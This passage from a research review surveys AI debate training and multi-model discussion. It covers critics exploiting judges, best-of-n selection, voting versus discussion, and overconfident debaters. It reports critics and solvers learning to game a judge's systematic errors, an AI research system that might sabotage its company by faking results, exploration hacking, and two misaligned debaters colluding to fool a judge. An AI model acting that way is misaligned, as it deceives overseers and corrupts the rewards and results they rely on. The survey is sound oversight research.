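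Mathematics may also be unusually favourable to debate, because a false step can often be shown to be false. Persuasive nonsense is probably harder to tell from a good argument when the question is, say, which research direction is most promising. The judge and debaters came from the same family of models, so their relationship may be a poor guide to the one between a person and a far more capable AI.

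Simpler remedies did not work even in mathematics. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of assessing one, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster, apparently because the judge often picked a solution for reasons other than correctness. Making the solver write short numbered steps led to a lower peak and a faster decline.

### Better answers under a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent project that had more mixed results. In that project, the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B acted as both solver and critic on competition mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to attack solutions harshly whether or not they contained an error, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

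The solver's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training compares several answers to the same question. If the judge accepts 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, a right answer gets 0.3 more reward on average. If the critic's attacks reduce those figures to 30% and 10%, a right answer still gets 0.2 more, so training still favours it, even though the judge now rejects most right answers. The judge's decline may be acceptable for a while to a developer who keeps only the solver's answers. But training stops working if the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge rejects everything, because right and wrong answers then get the same reward.

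The difficulty of the task probably explains part of the difference between the two experiments. Qwen3-30B-A3B could already solve most of its problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other researchers limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If 95 of 100 solutions are right, an honest critic can win only five times. It can win more often only by persuading the judge that correct solutions are wrong. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, about a quarter of the held-out solutions were still wrong at the peak, so a critic had more to gain from looking for real errors.

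Their critic also had a strict word limit, which they added after a critic without one took over. The experiments also differed in their models and training methods, so the comparison can't show how much each difference mattered. Neither experiment produced an honest critic, but the DeepMind rules kept the critic's dishonesty from ruining the reward.

### Selection as a substitute for training

Reinforcement learning on debates is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tried a substitute that doesn't train the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. For each exchange, the judge, Qwen3.6-35B, rated how likely the solution was to be right. The researchers then selected the texts that did best, assuming that training would lead a model to write similar ones.

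Best-of-$n$ selection means drawing $n$ solutions at random from a pool of $N$, with repeats allowed, and keeping the one with the highest score. If $k$ is a solution's rank, from 1 for the lowest score to $N$ for the highest, the probability of keeping it is

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top solution has an 18% chance of being drawn, compared with 2% for a single draw. To imitate a trained critic, the researchers did the same with the critiques but kept the one that lowered the judge's score most. Suppose a wrong solution scores 0.9 on its own and a right one 0.8. If the most damaging critiques reduce those scores to 0.3 and 0.7, the right solution will be selected instead of the wrong one.

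The main tests used 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the score but lowered accuracy, so even this mild selection pressure led to solutions that exploited the judge's errors. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles but reduced it on proofs, where letting the solver reason at greater length worked better than debate.

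Selecting the most damaging critique instead of an ordinary one made almost no difference. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while selecting the most damaging one added little except on programming problems with rebuttals. This suggests that additional critiques helped mainly by averaging out the judge's mistakes, and casts some doubt on the need for an adversary that gets better at winning.

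In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that using a critic that was not trained along with the solver gave results similar to, or worse than, using no critic. They concluded that training both is essential.

The most likely explanation is that selection can only choose among texts the model already writes, one problem at a time, while RL can teach the solver a habit that works on the same judge, or gets past the same critic, on thousands of problems. Such habits seem to carry over easily to new problems. In the DeepMind experiment, the reward on new problems stayed much closer to the reward on training problems when it came from a judge than when answers could be checked. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge has much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. An ordinary critic may therefore be good enough until the solver learns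 to get round it.

Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of learning across problems, and that its result on critics is inconclusive because the small sample could hide a modest benefit. To save money, the debaters worked without private reasoning. A critic might therefore raise several false objections before finding a real one, which would give the judge reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason privately before objecting might gain more from selection.

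### What a safety argument would need

Buhl and colleagues set out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate training for safety. Their example is an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by faking results. The system works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours, sends back a paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The argument that this is safe has four main claims:

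1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well, so neither debater could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. When both debaters play well, the system gives wrong answers in no more than a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small in use, because the company keeps training the system by debate on the work it is doing.
4. The system can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

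The 2026 experiments are most relevant to the first claim. Kenton and colleagues' solver and critic both stopped improving and showed no obvious cycles, which suggests that training had settled but doesn't show that they were playing as well as they could. The solver remained below the level it reached with checkable answers, and the critic could judge solutions well but couldn't convince the judge.

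Training can also settle too early if a model avoids trying arguments that would earn a high reward, because training then never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a guarantee against it a major gap in their argument, and Brown and colleagues' results suggest that the weak judges and long exchanges typical of debate could make it worse. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that two already misaligned debaters could cooperate to fool the judge, so debate training would have to begin before a model is inclined to do that.

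The second claim has two parts. A debate that follows one line of argument must give the same result as an examination of every line, and that full examination must usually be right. The experiments hardly test the first part, because their debates had one critique and at most one rebuttal, while Buhl and colleagues have in mind prover-estimator debate, which splits a question repeatedly. The experiments are more relevant to the second part, which depends on the judge. Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to cancel out during training, but not its systematic ones. One critic won almost every debate when it had no word limit, which shows that a critic can learn to exploit systematic errors during training. Carro and colleagues, reviewing these experiments in October 2026, still list judge exploitation as an open problem.

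There is some indirect evidence for the third claim. Continued training can keep a system honest only if it doesn't eventually damage the system, and training with debate avoided such damage for many steps, while training with the judge alone did not. But the problems were of the same kind throughout. A system doing research would meet new kinds of work, and its errors could increase before further training corrected them.

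None of the experiments tests the fourth claim, which depends on how many harmful actions sabotage would take and how many the system could take undetected. Suppose the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and needs 20 harmful ones to produce a convincing false paper. If errors are independent, a 1% error rate gives it about a 0.3% chance of making 20 or more, while a 2% error rate gives it about an even chance. The developer would therefore need to know the precise error rate on work that nobody can easily check. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the system would use each undetected error to do as much harm as possible. In 2025 they judged that the argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

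## Models that discuss a question with one another

In a group discussion, models answer a question, read one another's answers and answer again. Unlike debate training, this doesn't require a judge whose verdicts are worth learning from. Anyone with access to a chatbot can run such a discussion without training a model or knowing the right answer.

### Answer, read, revise

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the procedure that later work builds on. The experiments mostly used several copies of one model, and each copy read the others' reasoning as well as their answers.

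In one of their examples, discussion led a model to the right answer when both models had started with wrong ones, which a vote between their first answers couldn't have done. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. When she has 40% of it, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to begin the download again. ChatGPT's first answer was 120 minutes, because it treated the first 40% as saved. The first answer from Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was 100. After receiving Bard's answer, ChatGPT changed its own to 160 minutes, which is right: 40 before the restart, 20 for the restart and 100 for the whole file.

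Most of the tests used three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of discussion. Du and colleagues compared discussion with a vote only where they could easily match the answers.

| | One answer | Vote | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.0% | 69.0% | 81.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 63.9% | – | 71.1% |
| Facts in biographies | 66.0% | – | 73.8% |

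GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these gains are mainly of historical interest. They are also less certain than they look, because the first three tests had only 100 questions each, and in school mathematics the four-point lead over voting is about the size of the standard error. The discussion also used at least six answers per question, while the vote used only three.

The copies were quick to agree with one another. When prompted to trust their own answers more, they discussed the question for longer and reached better answers. Groups nearly always agreed in the end, but sometimes on a wrong answer, which the models then confidently affirmed.

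### What a vote does on its own

Suppose three models are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right on 34.3% of questions and exactly two on 44.1%, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time without any discussion. If the models always err together, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one model. If they err together on half the questions and independently on the other half, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

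A large group of models can vote for the right answer even when each model is usually wrong, as long as the wrong votes are split among different answers. If the right answer gets 40% of the votes on average and three wrong ones get 20% each, the right answer will nearly always win. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, adding voters makes the group more likely to be wrong. Voting therefore misses the same consistent mistakes that semantic entropy does.

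A vote among models is less reliable when they share errors, much like a jury's vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula by which five models count as only 1.7 independent ones if their answers have a correlation of 0.5.

To find out what discussion adds, researchers have to compare its result with a vote on the answers the models gave beforehand.

### Why talking may add nothing

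In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison with five copies of a small open model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. They tried nine kinds of discussion. The copies talked for two, three or five rounds, and they read all the other answers, read only some of them, or had a central model combine them.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
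|---|---|---|
| One model | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Worst discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |

The vote beat every kind of discussion, and it was much cheaper. It needed five answers per question, while the best discussions needed 15.

For Qwen, the whole difference comes from arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the discussion with the best overall score 76%. On the other six benchmarks, the same discussion averaged 73.4% and the vote 73.2%. Llama's vote still leads by about two points without arithmetic. The safer conclusion from these experiments is therefore that discussion added nothing, rather than that it generally does harm.

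Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which each participant resembles an urn of balls. Suppose an urn contains seven balls for the right answer and three for wrong ones. The participant draws its answer at random, so it is right 70% of the time. It then reads the group's five answers, including its own, and adds a ball for each. If the others are equally good, 3.5 of those answers will be right on average, and the expected share of balls for the right answer is (7 + 3.5)/(10 + 5), or 70% again. One discussion may raise the share to 80%, if all five answers are right, and another may lower it to 47%, if all five are wrong, but on average nothing changes. In general,

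$$\mathbb{E}[p_{t+1}] = \frac{S\,p_t + n\,p_t}{S + n} = p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the right answer in round $t$, $S$ is the number of balls in the urn and $n$ is the number of answers the participant reads. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale.

The proof assumes that the answers a participant reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. It also assumes that the participant counts those answers without weighing the reasoning behind them, and the result depends mostly on this second assumption. In the download example, ChatGPT found an answer that neither model had given, instead of adding a ball for Bard's 100 minutes. The theorem shows that discussion can't raise average accuracy among models that only count answers, but experiments are needed to find out whether real models only do that.

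The same urn model implies that a group should vote before it talks. Suppose each of three participants has an urn with seven balls for the right answer and three for a single wrong one. Their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time at the start and 78.0% after one round of discussion. If one answer from the group counts as much as a participant's whole starting opinion, the vote after that round is right 74.5% of the time. Each participant is still right 70% of the time on average, but all three have now read the same answers, so they are wrong together more often.

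Choi and colleagues describe the average accuracy of their five copies as essentially flat from round to round, which fits the theory, but their raw figures show it falling on some benchmarks. In arithmetic, the group of Qwen copies was right only 67% of the time after three rounds in which each copy read all the others' solutions, while a single copy working alone was right 81% of the time. Neutral drift does not easily explain a fall that large. Reading the other solutions seems to have made the copies worse at arithmetic.

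Discussion sometimes did about as well as the vote, or slightly better. When the copies of Qwen played different roles, such as a doctor and a psychologist, discussion scored 84.2% on medical questions and the vote 82.4%. In school mathematics with roles, the vote was still well ahead, at 93.7% against 89.0%. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the vote and the best discussion scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tested.

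### Training models to discuss

Discussion should raise average accuracy if the models can tell a sound solution from a flawed one. Liu and colleagues add this ability to the urn model and call it private critique. After reading the others, a participant also adds some balls according to its own assessment of their reasoning. If that assessment puts $\delta$ more balls on the right answer than the participant's existing belief would have, the expected probability of the right answer rises by

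$$\frac{\delta}{S + C}$$

where $C$ is the number of balls added in the round. Because $S$ grows every round, each further round helps less. Meanwhile the participants' answers become more alike, which weakens the vote. Discussion should therefore help at first and then stall or do harm, and Liu and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then decline on three of their four sets of mathematics problems.

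Self-debate RL trains a single model to make better assessments. The model first writes eight solutions to a problem. In the more successful version, a program then picks one solution with the most common final answer and one with the second most common. It shows the model both in random order and prompts it to answer again. The model earns a reward for a correct answer at either stage. The table gives average accuracy for five copies of the model with one round of discussion.

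| | Ordinary RL, vote | Ordinary RL, discussion | Self-debate RL, vote | Self-debate RL, discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.8% | 33.6% | 34.1% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.8% | 52.9% | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2% | 53.6% | 56.7% | 61.6% |

Discussion made hardly any difference after ordinary RL, much as Choi and colleagues would predict, but it raised the vote's score by 1.7 to 4.9 points after self-debate RL.

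The discussion used ten answers and the vote only five, so the comparison is uneven. Other results in the same paper allow a fairer comparison for the two smaller models, and there most of the discussion's advantage disappears. A discussion among three copies, which takes six answers, reached 35.1% with the 3-billion-parameter model and 54.4% with the 4-billion-parameter one, while a vote on five answers reached 34.1% and 54.2%.

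The 8-billion-parameter model gained most from discussion, but its results don't show whether discussion beats a vote on the same number of answers. On a set of problems from a 2024 school competition, a vote on five answers was right 33.3% of the time, a discussion with ten answers 37.9%, and a vote on 32 answers 43.4%. A vote on ten answers would probably score between 33.3% and 43.4%, which could be higher or lower than the discussion's score.

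Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, train separate models to write and to correct. Three generators answer the question, and three critics read those answers and write their own. All six start from the same model with 1.5 billion parameters. Leaving aside a small adjustment for length, a critic's training signal is

$$A = 2\,(c - g)$$

where $c$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $g$ is the share of generators that were right. A critic gains 2 for a right answer when every generator has failed, but only 0.67 when two of the three have already succeeded. If it is wrong when two of them were right, it loses 1.33. The signal is meant to reward correcting the generators more than repeating them.

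On five sets of mathematics problems, the trained critics averaged 41.9%, and untrained copies in the same roles averaged 39.9%. The special signal may not explain this improvement, because critics trained without it scored 0.8 points lower than those trained with it, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.095).

The step from generators to critics brought a larger gain, from 36.7% to 41.9%. Part of that gain could be a form of voting, since a critic that reads three answers can copy the most common one. The process also generates about 33,800 tokens per question. Pulici and colleagues say they haven't compared it with voting that uses the same amount of computation, so they can't claim it is the more efficient method.

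Neither project has shown that trained discussion beats voting when both use the same amount of computation. But Liu and colleagues show that training can make discussion useful to models that otherwise gained nothing from it.

### Confidence rises while models argue

A model should become less confident when it reads a good objection. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) tested this with ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. In the main experiment, different models argued for and against six policy motions in 60 three-round debates. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 77.7% after the rebuttals and 83.3% at the end.

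In 61.7% of these debates, both sides finished more than 75% confident of winning, even though their chances must add up to 100%. In a single debate, each model might have had some grounds for optimism that the other lacked, because neither had seen its opponent's speech from the current round. That can't explain the average, however. Half of all debaters win, so calibrated debaters would state 50% on average, and these ended about 33 points too high.

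That conclusion doesn't depend on who won, which matters because the panel of AI judges was unreliable. Different judges disagreed about the same debate, one judge could reverse its own verdict, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time.

Three further experiments had each model debate a copy of itself:

| | After opening speech | After final speech |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% |
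| Also told that the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |
| Both sides see each other's figures | 63.5% | 74.2% |

Even models that started from the correct figure drifted away from it. Asking models to consider explicitly how the opponent could win worked better, limiting the rise in confidence to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%. People also show this kind of overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite an earlier study in which American college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average.

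Policy motions have no right answer, so the experiment measured the models' confidence that they would win, not that they were correct. Still, the models became more confident as they read arguments against their own case, which is a reason for caution in using a debater's stated confidence as evidence, as prover-estimator debate does.

A model's token probabilities might reveal more than its statements. In *The Confident Liar*, a paper from a student workshop at the ACL conference on computational linguistics, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models that scored work against a rubric, with a Constructor building an answer and an Auditor checking it. Another model graded the reasoning of both and flagged critical failures. Low token probabilities indicated the Constructor's failures fairly well (AUROC 0.804), but were not much better than chance at indicating the Auditor's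 (0.634).

These scores compare sound and flawed reasoning from the same role. They don't show that the less confident speaker is wrong when the two disagree, and the gap between the roles is a reason to doubt it. A failure here also means that one model judged the reasoning to be flawed, not that the final answer was wrong.

### Passing confidence between models

Models in a discussion could use confidence to decide whose answer should count for more. Choi and colleagues estimated how much a perfect confidence signal would help by letting each copy of Qwen keep its answer once it was right. After five rounds in which every copy read all the others' answers, average accuracy was about 83%, compared with 71% for an ordinary discussion. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because the rule also preserves lucky guesses. A model guessing at random among four options would have an 82% chance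 of picking the right one at least once in six attempts.

Nobody has such a signal in practice, so Choi and colleagues used the majority answer instead and told copies that already agreed with it to keep their answers. The best average for Qwen was about 76%, clearly better than ordinary discussion but no better than the vote on the first answers.

Stated confidence could provide a signal that the vote doesn't already contain. If there are two possible answers and the models err independently, the best weight for the vote of a model with probability $p$ of being right is

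$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time. The weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the first model's vote always decides the answer, and the group is right 90% of the time. An unweighted majority would be right 79.2% of the time.

Now suppose the first model still states 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time. The weights don't change, so the group again follows this overconfident model and is right 60% of the time, while an unweighted majority of the three models would be right 64.8% of the time.

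Overconfidence does not affect a weighted vote if it inflates every model's weight by the same factor, for example by doubling all three. It does harm when some models are more overconfident than others, or when a model is most overconfident about the questions it gets wrong. A weighted vote therefore needs confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones and are comparable between models. RLCR's training seems to have achieved enough of this for a weighted vote among one model's own answers to beat a simple majority. In human juries, by contrast, weighting votes by confidence barely changed the verdicts.

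Shared errors are a separate problem, which calibrating each model doesn't solve. Suppose two models each give an answer 90% confidence. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9 × 9 = 81 to 1, or nearly 99%, but if both learned the answer from the same mistaken web page, the second opinion adds nothing. In a discussion, a model may also adopt another's mistaken answer and repeat it with high confidence, so that readers count one mistake as two pieces of evidence.

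Du and colleagues suggested measuring a model's confidence by how easily it gives up its answer when others disagree, rather than by the figure it states. When asked directly, their copies reported high confidence in everything, but they quickly changed answers on which they had differed and kept those they had all given. This measure is better than a figure that never varies, but a misconception that every copy shares would presumably be the hardest to give up. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reaches a related conclusion in theory, that methods without outside feedback should work when the pretrained model is already a good guide to the right answers.

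Letting models see one another's confidence is not enough to correct it. When Prasad and Nguyen let debaters see each other's confidence ratings, opening confidence was practically the same as when the ratings were private, and it then rose by about the same amount. In a third of the debates, both sides still ended more than 75% confident. The debaters had a reason to bluff, though, and models with a common goal might make better use of the ratings.

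Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative version of debate in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two models start with different answers, one of them right. In each round, they look for the point on which their disagreement depends, update their confidence in each answer, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. A weaker model then judges which answer is right. On very hard academic questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate in which neither model could change its answer. Judging after that debate was no more accurate than choosing between the two answers at random, which would give 50%.

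The theory behind the method requires reasonably calibrated models. A model that picks the wrong one of two answers must have given the right one less than a 50% chance, so its Brier score on that question is at least 0.25. Its error rate is therefore at most four times its average Brier score. This guarantee is weak, since an average score of 0.15 still allows up to 60% errors. It also fails under the paper's definition of the score, which compares a model's confidence with its own choice instead of the truth. Under that definition, a model that always gave the right answer a 10% chance would always choose wrongly but score 0.01, close to the perfect score of 0.

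The models can also talk each other into the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. A model that has the right answer but too little confidence in it may give way to one that is confidently wrong. The judge then sees no disagreement that could prompt a closer look, and Jiang and colleagues assume that it will almost always accept the agreed answer.
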